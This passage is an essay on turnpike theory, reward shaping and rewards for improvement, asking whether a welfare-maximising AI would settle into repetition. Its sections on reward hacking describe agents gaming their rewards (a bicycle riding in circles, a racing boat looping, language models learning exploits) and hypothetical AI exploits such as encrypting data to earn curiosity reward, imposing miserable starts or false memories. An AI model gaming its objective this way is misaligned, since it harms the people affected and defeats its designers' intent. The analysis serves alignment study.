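Quantities such as the size of a fish stock vary continuously, so a model of them has infinitely many states and the agent may never return to exactly the same one. Turnpike theorems cover many of these cases. The economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow introduced the name in 1958, after the American word for a toll road. On a long journey, a driver saves time by going a little out of the way to reach the fast road, staying on it for most of the distance and leaving it near the end.

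Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, defines a problem as having the turnpike property if there is a steady state such that, for any margin around it, optimal paths spend only a limited number of periods outside that margin. For a given margin, the limit must be the same for every horizon and for all starting points within a given distance of the steady state. If the limit is 20 periods, an optimal path spends at least 80 of 100 periods near the steady state, or 999,980 of a million.

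In one of Grüne's examples, a company invests x and receives 5x^0.34 one period later. It reinvests part of this and spends the rest, aiming to maximise the sum of the logarithms of its spending in each period. The best steady level of investment is about 2.23, which returns about 6.57 and leaves about 4.34 to spend. Grüne computed the optimal plans for horizons from 5 to 19 periods. In each one, investment moves quickly to about 2.23, stays close to it, and falls to zero at the end because no later periods remain to benefit from it. Lengthening the horizon adds periods in the middle and leaves the beginning and end much the same.

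The condition behind many turnpike theorems is strict dissipativity. It comes from physics and engineering, where a dissipative system loses stored energy. For welfare, we can think of the stored energy as reserves that an agent can run down for a temporary gain. The condition then requires that, in every period:

welfare − best steady welfare ≤ fall in reserves − waste

The waste is zero at the best steady state and grows with distance from it. So the agent can do better than the steady state for a while, as the company can by reinvesting less, but only by using up reserves, some of which are wasted.

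Adding up these inequalities over the whole horizon gives the theorem. Suppose drawing down reserves can add at most 20 points of welfare, and moving to the steady state and staying there loses at most 10 points on the way. An optimal plan must do at least as well as that, so it can waste at most 30 points in total. If every period outside the margin of error wastes at least half a point, there can be at most 60 such periods, however long the horizon is. The proof works only if reserves have a lower limit, since otherwise the agent could draw them down for ever.

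In *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems*, Faulwasser, Korda and colleagues (2015) prove that strict dissipativity leads to a turnpike if the agent can approach the steady state fast enough. Strict dissipativity also ensures that no plan has a better long-run average than staying at the steady state. Conversely, they prove that if optimal paths have a turnpike at a steady state, then no plan beats that state on average, and under mild further conditions the dissipation inequality holds along those paths. Dissipativity is therefore close to the exact condition for optimal paths to spend most of their time near a steady state, at least in models of this kind.

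In *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) use a fishing example to explain how paths enter and leave a turnpike. In their model, the best steady state has a fish density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. If the stock starts at 0.5, the optimal plan is not to fish until it recovers to 2.75. If it starts at 4.5, the plan is to fish at the maximum rate of 5 until it falls to 2.75. The fishing rate then stays at 2.25 until shortly before the end, when it rises to the maximum because nobody will need the remaining fish. With an infinite horizon there is no such ending, and in models that proceed in steps, paths with the turnpike property approach the steady state and stay near it permanently.

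### When a cycle beats a steady state

The loop of 10 and 6 gives a higher total than resting at 7 because the agent cannot stay at 10. Cycles can do better than a steady state in continuous models for a similar reason, when the best conditions are impossible to maintain or take a lot of resources to maintain.

In *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, Trélat and Zuazua (2025) discuss a point that circles the centre of a plane by itself and a controller that can push it. The controller incurs a penalty for pushing and for letting the point be in the wrong place. The single best steady state is half a unit from the centre, but holding the point there takes a constant push and incurs a penalty of 0.5 per unit of time, while circling at a distance of 3 incurs none. Over a horizon of 100 that starts and ends near the centre, the best plan that stays near the steady state has a total penalty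 of about 52.4, compared with about 45.7 for going out to the circle and back.

Nearly all of the second figure comes from travelling to the circle and back, so a longer horizon would hardly increase it. For a horizon of 1,000, the cost would be roughly 502 for the steady state and 46 for the circle. With a horizon of only 80, the steady state would probably have the lower cost.

Human welfare may sometimes work like this. People enjoy a meal more when they are hungry and a rest more when they are tired. An AI that couldn't alter these responses might get the highest total by alternating hunger with meals and work with rest. Even an AI that could alter minds might choose a loop. In the earlier example, the AI resets a mind's expectations before the mind gets used to something wonderful, so the mind returns to the same state again and again.

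The optimal path for a momentary objective can also avoid both a standstill and a loop. Trélat and Zuazua describe systems with a ring-shaped region where the natural motion never settles or repeats. No point in the ring carries a penalty, so the best plan over a long horizon is to enter the ring and drift. However, the change comes from the system's own motion, and the controller would do just as well by standing still in the ring if that carried no penalty.

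### Growth, depletion and chance

Both kinds of theorem rely on bounds. If the ladder had no top and each rung were worth 1 more than the last, the agent would have a reason to climb for ever. Grüne gives an example in which a quantity doubles at every step unless a controller pushes it back, and only pushing is penalised. If the quantity has to stay between −2 and 2, the optimal plan keeps it near zero most of the time. Without those bounds, the optimal plan is never to push, so the quantity grows without end and the turnpike property no longer holds.

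Momentary welfare might have a ceiling even if it never stops rising. Suppose its level in period n is 10 − 1/n, which gives 9, 9.5, 9.67 and so on. Every period is better than the one before, but after period 100 the level rises by less than 0.01 in total, so welfare is almost constant from then on.

A system can also grow without otherwise changing. The turnpike that Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow described is a path on which an economy grows at its fastest steady rate while the proportions of its different kinds of capital stay fixed. Bostrom's AI could similarly run more and more copies of the same blissful minute.

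Resources that run out cause a different problem. If a civilisation burns fuel it can't replace, the world as a whole never returns to an earlier state while the fuel lasts. Every plan may then end in the same exhausted state with the same long-run average welfare, so an AI couldn't use that average to choose between plans. It would have to maximise total welfare instead, and the people it looked after could still lead unchanging lives. Suppose there are 16 units of fuel for four periods, and welfare in each period is the square root of the fuel used. Using 4 units each time gives a welfare of 2 in every period, for a total of 8. A rising schedule of 1, 1, 5 and 9 units gives only about 7.2. The AI would therefore keep welfare constant as the fuel ran down, because each extra unit used in a period adds less welfare than the last.

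When outcomes are partly random, the agent's future may vary even if its plan is fixed. Suppose each day is sunny or rainy with equal probability, and the best plan is to walk in the sun, which is worth 9, and read in the rain, which is worth 7. The agent does the same thing every time it rains, but its days never form a repeating pattern. Chance therefore provides some variety but no direction, because sunny days are no more common later on than at the start.

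Turnpike theory is less complete for random systems than for predictable ones. Faulwasser and Grüne reported in 2020 that economists had proved many results for particular problems, but that a thorough general theory was missing. Trélat and Zuazua cite newer results, including exponential turnpike theorems, in which a path's distance from the turnpike shrinks exponentially with time from either end of the horizon.

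### Discounting and memory

An agent that discounts future rewards still tends to repeat itself, but discounting can change what it repeats. In the earlier example, suppose the agent can stay at the top of the ladder and must choose between climbing it and entering the two-state loop. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth about 81 and the climb only 61, because the rewards at the top come too late. With a factor of 0.99, the climb is worth about 865 and the loop 801. Zhong and Ye note that, in deterministic worlds, a discount factor close enough to 1 leads to a plan that also has the best long-run average reward. With a lower factor, the agent can stay in an inferior loop for ever, because it would make the same choice each time round. Faulwasser and Grüne add that many turnpike results still hold under discounting in models with discrete time steps, but that the question was largely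 open for continuous time when they wrote.

A record of the past can also prevent a loop, but only if the record never returns to an earlier value. Suppose engineers add a list of the last hundred days to the state. There are still finitely many augmented states, so some optimal plan still ends in a cycle, and the list repeats along with everything else. This is true even if the reward depends on the list. A path-dependent objective therefore does not necessarily prevent repetition, and one that rewards gains may even encourage it by making it worthwhile to fall and rise again.

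An objective that scored each experience only the first time would need a list of every experience so far. If the supply of new experiences were endless, the list would keep growing and the future would never repeat. If there were only a million, the AI would run out after a million periods. From then on every experience would score zero, and the AI would be indifferent between repeating one of them and going through them all again.

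### Ties

This indifference matters well before an AI runs out of new experiences. Suppose a million different states are each worth 10, no state is worth more, and moving between them doesn't reduce welfare. Staying in one state is then optimal, but so is visiting a new one every period or moving among them at random. A momentary objective gives the AI no reason to seek or avoid change here.

Small losses of welfare then determine whether the AI moves. If each move lowers welfare by 0.001, the AI stands still, because moving every period would reduce its average from 10 to 9.999. If staying put lowers welfare by 0.001 instead, perhaps because holding things in place takes energy, the AI keeps moving. But it could do that by alternating between two states, so even a penalty for standing still may produce very little variety.

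If the costs are equal too, the outcome depends on how the AI's software breaks ties. In the version of Howard's policy iteration that Asadi and colleagues study, the agent keeps its current choice unless another is strictly better. If it has to switch and several options are equally good, it takes the one that comes first in a fixed order. An AI that worked like this would settle into a fixed routine, however many equally good alternatives it had. One that chose at random among the best options each time would keep varying what it did.

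Engineers could take advantage of ties by adding a small reward for novelty. If each move subtracts 0.001 from the total, a bonus of 0.002 for each new state would make the AI explore all million of them, with almost no loss of momentary welfare. But the bonus would lead the AI only to alternatives within 0.001 of the best. Whether this is enough depends partly on how finely the AI measures welfare. Many experiences might tie at 10 on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, while a scale with twenty decimal places might leave a single best experience.

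When two steady states are equally good, the starting point can also determine which one a system stays near. Trélat and Zuazua study a system with two such states, at about 0.06 and 1.96. When the system must end at 1 after two units of time, the optimal path spends most of its time near the lower state if it starts below a critical value between 1.16 and 1.17, and near the higher state if it starts above that value. An AI choosing between two equally good unchanging futures might pick the one it could reach from the present with less loss of welfare.

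### Applying the results to a real future

The theorem about finite worlds doesn't by itself justify the word "short" in premise 3, because it places no useful limit on the length of a loop. A loop can pass through every state once before repeating, and a world with only 300 features that can each be on or off has about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A civilisation on a loop that long would never notice it.

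A stronger reason to expect a short loop, or none, is that the more control an AI has over matter and minds, the fewer obstacles it faces to holding the best state. No long-run average can exceed the score of the best single state. If the AI can reach that state and hold it, staying there is optimal, and any plan that spends a fixed share of its time in lower-scoring states does worse. A longer loop can score higher only if the AI can't reach or hold the best state, and can score the same only if other states are just as good. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion in the cases that worry people most, provided that the AI knows which state is best and that there are no important ties.

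Which quantities stay constant also depends on what the state describes. Trélat and Zuazua give the example of a runner in a 1,500-metre race, whose best plan is to run at a nearly constant speed between the start and the finish. The runner's position keeps changing because the quantity being minimised depends on time and effort, not on position itself. Similarly, art or fashion in a civilisation could keep changing if the changes had no effect on welfare and used no resources.

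A flat civilisation could consist of people whose lives all improve. Suppose there are always equal numbers of people in each of four stages of life, with welfare levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8. As the oldest die, the same number are born. Average welfare is always 5, so the civilisation as a whole never gets better, but everyone in it lives the uphill life from Velleman's comparison. An AI that maximises momentary welfare would not preserve this arrangement if it could create people at the fourth stage and keep them there. That would raise the average from 5 to 8, but people's lives would no longer improve.

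## How a reward for improvement can be met without worthwhile progress

An AI with a reward for improvement would look for the easiest way to earn it. The simplest such reward is the change in welfare since the previous period, w(t) − w(t−1). Over four periods, the changes add up like this:

(w2 − w1) + (w3 − w2) + (w4 − w3) = w4 − w1

Each level in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. Only the first and last levels affect this telescoping sum, however long the future is.

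| Path | Welfare | Sum of changes | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Late jump | 2, 2, 2, 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Zigzag | 2, 8, 2, 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Early jump | 2, 8, 8, 8 | 6 | 26 |

An AI that pursued only the reward for improvement could leave everyone miserable for a thousand years and raise them to the highest level of welfare on the last day. If the reward were added to the sum of welfare levels over time, the AI would raise everyone to the highest level early, as it would without the reward. Either way, it would have no reason to prefer steady improvement.

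### A reward that makes no difference

Engineers often give a learning agent extra rewards to guide it towards a goal that it would rarely reach by trial and error. They call this shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards of the following form:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential, Φ, can be any rule that gives each state a number. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are optimal.

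The reason is again a telescoping sum. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + ... = −Φ(s1)

if γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. The total depends only on the starting state, so it raises or lowers the score of every plan by the same amount. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of course slides on the theorem, points out that it therefore preserves nearly optimal policies too.

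If the potential is momentary welfare, F is a reward for improvement, and the theorem implies that an AI would behave exactly as it would have done without it. Using the plain change in welfare instead doesn't help. With discounting, the plain changes add up to

(1 − γ) × (discounted sum of later welfare) − starting welfare

When the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted sum of rewards for improvement equals 1 per cent of the discounted sum of later welfare, minus a constant. The two sums rank plans in the same order, so a reward that seems to depend on the past is equivalent to a momentary objective.

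Engineers use such rewards because they speed up learning without changing the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a robot learning to move around, describes direct shaping as a reward for the level of some quantity and potential-based shaping as a reward for improvement in it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based rewards learns in the same way as one that starts with different estimates of how good its options are, so the reward works like a hint about where to look.

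Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, could make an inferior policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.) People who want an AI to value improvement for its own sake want to change the optimal policy, so that the AI accepts a lower total for a better trajectory. They therefore need a reward that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover, but Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards of this kind.

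### Falling in order to rise

One way to change the optimal policy is to give gains and losses different weights, as in the earlier formula. Let g be the weight on gains and l the weight on losses, and suppose that welfare runs from 0 to 10:

score = sum of levels + g × total gains − l × total losses

An AI that keeps everyone at 10 scores 20 every two periods. If it alternates between 10 and a level d points lower, the levels add up to 20 − d, the gain adds g × d, and the loss subtracts l × d. The score for two periods is then

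20 + (g − l − 1) × d

So alternating beats staying at 10 exactly when g − l is greater than 1. Gains must outweigh losses by enough to make up for the half of the time people spend at a lower level.

Once g exceeds l by more than 1, deeper falls score higher. With g at 3 and l at 1, alternating between 10 and 0 scores 30 every two periods, although average welfare drops from 10 to 5. Slow recovery would favour shallower falls. If welfare could rise by only 2 points per period, alternating between 10 and 8 would score 11 per period, while falling to 0 and climbing back to 10 would score about 8.3 per period.

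Equal weights on gains and losses prevent this, but if the weights are above 1, a life can score higher by starting low. With both weights at 2, a life with welfare levels of 10, 10, 10 and 10 scores 40, while one with levels of 0, 10, 10 and 10 scores 50. A larger penalty for losses makes no difference, because welfare never falls in the second life. An AI could not exploit this with people who are already alive, since lowering their welfare would count as a loss, but it could give everyone it created a miserable first period.

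The AI might also keep creating new people. With g at 2, a life that starts at 0 and then stays at 10 scores an average of 10 + 10/n per period over n periods. This average peaks at 15 when n is 2. An AI with room for a fixed number of people would therefore replace each person immediately after their welfare rises, unless its objective also counted death as a loss.

Even without gaming, limits on welfare restrict net improvement. A person's total gains minus total losses equal their last welfare level minus their first, which can't exceed 10. Someone who gained 1,000 points over a very long life would therefore have to lose at least 990.

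Rewarding the number of rises instead of their size would encourage tiny steps. If an AI earned one point for each period in which welfare rose, it could raise welfare from 9.9 to 10 in a thousand steps of 0.0001. This would earn 1,000 bonus points but produce about 50 fewer points of welfare than keeping it at 10, and nobody would notice the improvement.

### Agents that went in circles

Learning agents have found similar loopholes in practice. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it turned back towards the goal.

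Klassen gives a simplified version in which every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, a move forwards earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1. A round trip then earns 1 point, so the agent can eventually earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. If each move away from the goal loses an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. This version is potential-based, with the potential rising by 3 at each step towards the goal.

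The bicycle's reward at least measured movement towards the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where the reward measured only signs of progress. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

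DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. A potential-based version would have taken the points away when a target reappeared. An AI that tracked people's progress by counting milestones could go wrong in the same way. If graduating from university earned a bonus, for example, the AI might make people forget what they had learned so that they could graduate again.

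These agents were simple, and their tasks made the loopholes easy to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test of newer language models, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to exploit the reward through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. In other experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. The problems don't involve rewards for improvement, but the results show that an agent may fail to learn an exploit even when one exists. The calculations about g and l describe the best policy, which weak training may never reach.

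### Rewarding discovery

Knowledge has no obvious maximum, so it might seem a better thing to reward than welfare. Research on artificial curiosity began by rewarding surprise. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system that predicted its next observation and received a reward in proportion to its errors. He assumed that the system could learn from them.

Prediction errors don't always mean that an agent has something to learn, because they can come from noise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe this as the "Noisy TV" problem. An agent with a reward for surprise will get stuck watching a television that shows only static, because it can never predict the next image, even though it has nothing to learn.

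In 1991, Schmidhuber began rewarding improvements in prediction instead of errors. The later version of the idea, in Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), uses data compression. An agent stores everything it has observed and looks for patterns that let it store the same observations in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, makes it possible to describe many falling apples with one short formula. The agent's reward is the number of bits saved:

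reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

C is the number of bits needed to store the history with a given compressor. Both compressors must compress the same history, including the latest observations, so that the reward measures learning rather than a change in the data.

This solves the problem of the noisy television. The agent is bored both by a dark room, which it can already predict, and by static, which it will never be able to predict. Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains why people tire of a song they have just heard ten times but also dislike music that seems to have no pattern. It would also explain the grin he noticed in the mirror while learning to juggle three balls. On this account, science, art and humour all come from a desire for compression progress.

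Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, expecting it to lead to science and art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with this goal would instead build devices that encrypted very regular data, such as long strings of 1s, and then revealed the key.

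The encrypted string looks random, so the AI has to store all of it. Once it has the key, it can replace the string with a short description, such as "a million 1s, encrypted with this key". That saves nearly a million bits, and the device can then start again with a new key. The AI learns only the keys, which it arranged to have hidden from itself.

Steve Rayhawk raised a similar objection, and Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* sets it out in more detail. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that turns a short string of bits, called a seed, into a much longer string that looks random. A seed of n bits could produce 2^n bits of output. A 40-bit seed could therefore produce about a trillion bits, and an agent that learned the seed could store them all as those 40 bits and a short program.

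A simple piece of accounting shows why the exploit works. New observations add bits to the compressed history and learning removes them, so

total bits saved = starting length + bits added − final length

An agent can therefore increase its reward by finding data that takes many bits to store at first and few later. It receives no penalty when the history grows, just as the bicycle agent received none for riding away from the goal. With that penalty, the total reward would equal the starting length of the compressed history minus its final length. The agent would then do best by observing as little as possible, so the dark room would be its ideal environment.

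Schmidhuber's framework has some defences, since its agent gets bored with data that seems likely to remain incompressible. But the encrypted strings keep becoming compressible, so past experience gives the agent reason to expect further compression.

An agent with unlimited computing power would be harder to exploit. Looks points out that if the measure of compression ignores running time, the agent can write a short program that tries every seed until one fits the beginning of the string. Learning the seed then saves no bits. If the measure includes a logarithmic penalty for running time, the saving is at most about log n bits, or 5 bits when n is 40. However, Schmidhuber designed the principle for agents with limited computing power, which couldn't search through all the seeds.

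Schmidhuber's paper also makes a more modest claim than the one Yudkowsky attributes to the talk. It says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by others, and that curiosity is a useful addition. It explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful. This is a reasonable defence of curiosity as an aid to learning. But if a designer adds the two rewards together, the AI can increase the curiosity reward without limit by encrypting longer strings, and that reward may outweigh everything else.

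The objection also suggests that compression progress does not fully explain what people find interesting. People enjoy detective stories, which hide information and then reveal it, but few would enjoy a lifetime of decrypting strings of 1s. Looks concludes that people care about compression progress mainly when the data matters to them, as faces, relationships and music do.

More recent work aims to identify promising data before an agent spends much effort on it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat something as interesting if an agent can expect further compression progress from it. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the time since the last one grows, and find the same trend in experiments on three simple models of computation. This could help an agent avoid dead ends, but it might also lead it back to an encryption device, which produces breakthroughs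 regularly.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber are most interested in new data that helps compress the agent's existing knowledge, or that existing knowledge helps compress. Because this sounds closer to real discovery, a designer might try to reward only better compression of old data. But an AI could earn that reward by storing encrypted strings and collecting the keys a year later, since each key would make old data easier to compress.

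### What repairs leave open

Penalising losses prevents falling in order to rise if l is at least g − 1, but it doesn't prevent low starts. Keeping g at 1 or below prevents both. A rise can't be larger than the previous period's shortfall from 10, so the bonus then can't exceed that shortfall, and no sequence of levels can score higher than staying at 10.

Such a bonus can still affect what an AI does. With both weights at 0.5, Temkin's rising life scores 290 and the slightly richer declining life scores 213, so the AI would choose the rising one. But the AI would keep everyone at 10 if it could. A weight above 1 would make it accept avoidable low points.

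Another fix is to reward only new peaks, so that each level of welfare earns a bonus once. Going up and down then earns nothing extra. But the total bonus is g times the difference between the highest level and the first, so the AI still gains from a low start if g is above 1, and it still has no reason to raise welfare gradually. Once people reach the ceiling, they bring no more bonuses, but the AI could earn more by creating new people, who have no past peaks. The record of peaks must also reflect what really happened, or the AI could give people false memories of improvement.

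The earlier rule, which penalises time spent below a past peak, can instead lead an AI to withhold a good period or save it for the end of a person's life. Suppose someone will live for 20 periods at a welfare level of 8, and the AI could raise the second period to 10. This would add 2 points, but a penalty of 1 for each point below the peak would subtract 2 points in each of the 18 later periods.

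Capping the bonus limits the damage. If bonuses minus penalties can't exceed 20 points in total, the AI will never sacrifice more than 20 points of welfare to earn them. With g at 3 and l at 1, one fall from 10 to 0 and back would earn the full 20 points while losing 10 points of welfare, and the AI would then keep welfare at 10 forever. The cap puts the same limit on what the AI will sacrifice for real improvement. If the cap were reset every century, the AI might make welfare fall for one day each century to earn the bonus again.

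A designer could instead require improvement in something without a maximum, such as knowledge, but physical limits might eventually apply. In an essay on continuous improvement, Yudkowsky estimated that if value grew with the cube of a mind's size, increasing that value by 2 per cent a year would use up the atoms in the observable universe in about 28,000 years.

For compression progress, Looks suggests weighting data by its importance. The AI would be rewarded for savings on books or images of faces, but not for savings on pseudorandom strings. This blocks the original exploit but requires a list of what matters. It may also leave a loophole, because an AI could encrypt a copy of a book it had already read, and the designer would have to decide whether to treat the encrypted copy as a book or a meaningless string.

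Yudkowsky expects this kind of difficulty to recur. If designers penalise one bad option, the option that scores next highest for the AI will often be a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. People may miss these options because they look for plans that appeal to them, while the AI looks for plans with high scores. Testing may not reveal the problem either, since an AI might not be able to build encryption devices until after its designers have released it. Yudkowsky discusses several partial remedies, including giving AI systems limited tasks and designing them not to fully maximise their objectives.

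OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations or feedback, and thinks a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Anyone watching the game could see that the boat was not racing. Judging an AI's plan for the next thousand years would be harder, because a century of hardship followed by a recovery could be either a real achievement or a way of collecting the bonus.

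## What people value in a rising life and whether AI systems would learn it

Designers who can't write a good formula for improvement could let an AI learn one from human judgements, as OpenAI suggested after the boat its AI steered in a racing game went in circles. The AI would then learn whatever influences those judgements. Velleman expected people to prefer an improving life because it improves, but they might also prefer it because of how memory works or because other good things usually come with improvement. Psychologists have run experiments that partly separate these explanations.

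### Plans for dinners and weekends

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Eighty-six per cent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80 per cent of that group wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when asked to schedule both dinners, one in each month, 57 per cent put the Greek dinner first. The result was similar when the Greek dinner was replaced by a meal at home, which most of the students would have eaten anyway. An AI that learned only from the single-dinner question would conclude that people want good things soon, while one that learned from the two-dinner question would conclude that most people save the best for last.

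The time between events also matters. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to plan one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90 per cent chose to see the aunt first, but only 52 per cent did when the weekends were six months apart.

Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people prefer improvement partly because they look forward to good events, dread bad ones and get used to what they have. A sum of momentary welfare could reflect all these effects. But Loewenstein and Prelec also allow that people may judge a sequence by its ups and downs without imagining how it would feel. In that case people would care about the direction of change itself, although this preference might be only a habit of perception.

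A further study suggests that people prefer spreading good experiences out and ending with the best one to a steady rise. In the study, 52 museum visitors rated every possible order of five weekends, of which one was very enjoyable, two were moderately enjoyable and two were boring. The favourite order, with an average rating of 7.32 out of 10, was moderate, boring, moderate, boring, very enjoyable. The steadily rising order averaged 6.11, and the steadily falling order had the lowest average, 3.32.

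Loewenstein and Prelec's formula includes both preferences:

value = Σ u(t) + β Σ d(t) + σ Σ |d(t)|

Here u(t) is the welfare in period t, and d(t) is the shortfall in total welfare by the end of that period, compared with an even spread. A positive β favours improvement, and a negative σ favours even spreading. In the uphill life of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the shortfalls are 3, 4, 3 and 0, which add up to 10. In the downhill life they add up to −10. With β at 0.3 and σ at −0.1, the uphill life scores 22, a flat life at 5 scores 20 and the downhill life scores 16.

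When Loewenstein and Prelec fitted this formula to each person's ratings, β was positive for 77 per cent of people and σ was negative for 67 per cent. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.38 for a standard discounting formula, even when that formula could give later weekends more weight than earlier ones.

However, the part of the formula that rewards improvement is equivalent to giving each period the following weight, where n is the number of periods:

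1 + β × (t − (n + 1)/2)

With four periods and β at 0.3, the weights are 0.55, 0.85, 1.15 and 1.45. This part of the formula gives more weight to later welfare whether or not it is higher than earlier welfare, so the high values of β can't show that people value a rise in itself.

People's preference for spreading good experiences evenly is better evidence that they don't just add up moments. Among 51 museum visitors, 88 per cent preferred a French dinner on the third of five weekends to one on the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, 51 per cent preferred to have the French dinner first. The lobster dinner was the same in both plans, so under any weighted sum it should not have affected the choice. This preference for spacing violates separability, the condition on which Kahneman and colleagues based their argument for adding up moments, but it doesn't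 show that people prefer progress.

The ratings also don't measure how much people would sacrifice for a better order, because every sequence contained the same five weekends. It is unsafe to apply the formula to much longer sequences. With ten periods and β at 0.3, the first period's weight is −0.35 if we leave out the term for spreading, so an AI that used these weights would make the first period as bad as possible.

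### Ratings of whole lives

Dinners and weekends involve little achievement, and no hardship that later success could redeem. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) instead asked people to rate whole lives. In three studies, people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that continued for some mildly pleasant years. Diener and colleagues call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. People also thought a terrible life was more desirable if it had some extra years that were only moderately bad.

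Both results contradict the additive view. Suppose a wonderful life lasts 30 years at a welfare level of 9, for a total of 270. Five more years at 6 raise the total to 300 but lower the average, make the ending worse and turn a flat life into a declining one. Any of these changes could explain the lower rating. Diener and colleagues found a weaker effect when they put the extra years in the middle of the life, so the average can't be the whole explanation. But the results don't separate a dislike of decline from a tendency to judge a life by its ending.

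Optimising these ratings would be dangerous, because an AI that tried to produce the most highly rated lives would have a reason to end a wonderful life before it became merely pleasant. Few people would want this for themselves, which suggests that the ratings are a poor guide to what they value.

Even events after death affect how people rate a life. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, had 68 students rate 18 short life stories on scales from 0 to 100. In one story, Alex discovers a drug at 35 and enjoys worldwide praise until he dies at 75. His life scored 86 for goodness, but 58 in a version where the drug turns out after his death to have done more harm than good. In another, José, a political activist, spends 40 years in prison and dies there. His life scored 25, but 46 in a version where his country later honours him as a hero.

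Alex and José never learn what happens after their deaths, so neither a change in their feelings nor a rise in their welfare during life can explain these differences. Velleman's idea that later events can make earlier efforts worthwhile or pointless may explain them. But the students also changed their ratings of how much happiness each life contained, from 85 to 72 for Alex and from 30 to 39 for José. Rozin and Stellar suggest that a general impression of the life may have influenced these ratings, or that the students found it hard to set aside facts that Alex and José didn't know. The same mistakes could explain part of the change in the goodness ratings.

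How engaging the stories were does not alone explain how the students rated the lives. Another 38 undergraduates rated the stories for engagement, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the ratings of how good the lives were (0.06). The least engaging story was about Jerry, who works hard, raises two children and goes fly-fishing, yet his life was rated second best. Among stories with similarly good or bad endings, the correlation was higher, at about 0.4 to 0.5, but there were too few stories to rule out chance.

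*What makes a life meaningful?* (Fuhrer and Cova, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that order matters. Its first study found that people see more meaning in the lives of those who are successful, competent and committed to valuable goals. The second tested Kauppinen's objection to the philosopher Susan Wolf's account of meaning, and found that the meaning people see in a life depends on the events in it, their order and whether they form a coherent whole. This supports a path-dependent objective, but not necessarily one that rewards a rise. A coherent life might end in a noble defeat, and a life can be meaningful without going well for the person who lives it.

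### Remembered experiences

People may also prefer a rise because they remember some parts of an experience better than others. According to the peak-end rule, they judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 estimates of how strongly features of an experience correlate with people's later evaluations of it. The correlation for the peak and end was 0.58, about as strong as for the average of the whole experience and stronger than for its trend. Duration had almost no effect.

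The rule can rank the uphill life higher without assigning any value to improvement. The table below compares the plain sum, the average of the peak and the end, and Loewenstein and Prelec's formula with the same weights as before.

| Life | Sum | Average of peak and end | Loewenstein and Prelec's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 8 | 22 |
| 8, 2, 2, 8 | 20 | 8 | 19.4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
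| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | 5 | 16 |

Both the peak-end rule and Loewenstein and Prelec's formula rank the uphill life above the downhill one. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask people about less familiar lives, such as one that starts well, collapses and recovers. Someone who follows the peak-end rule will rate that life as highly as the uphill one, but someone who wants steady improvement will not.

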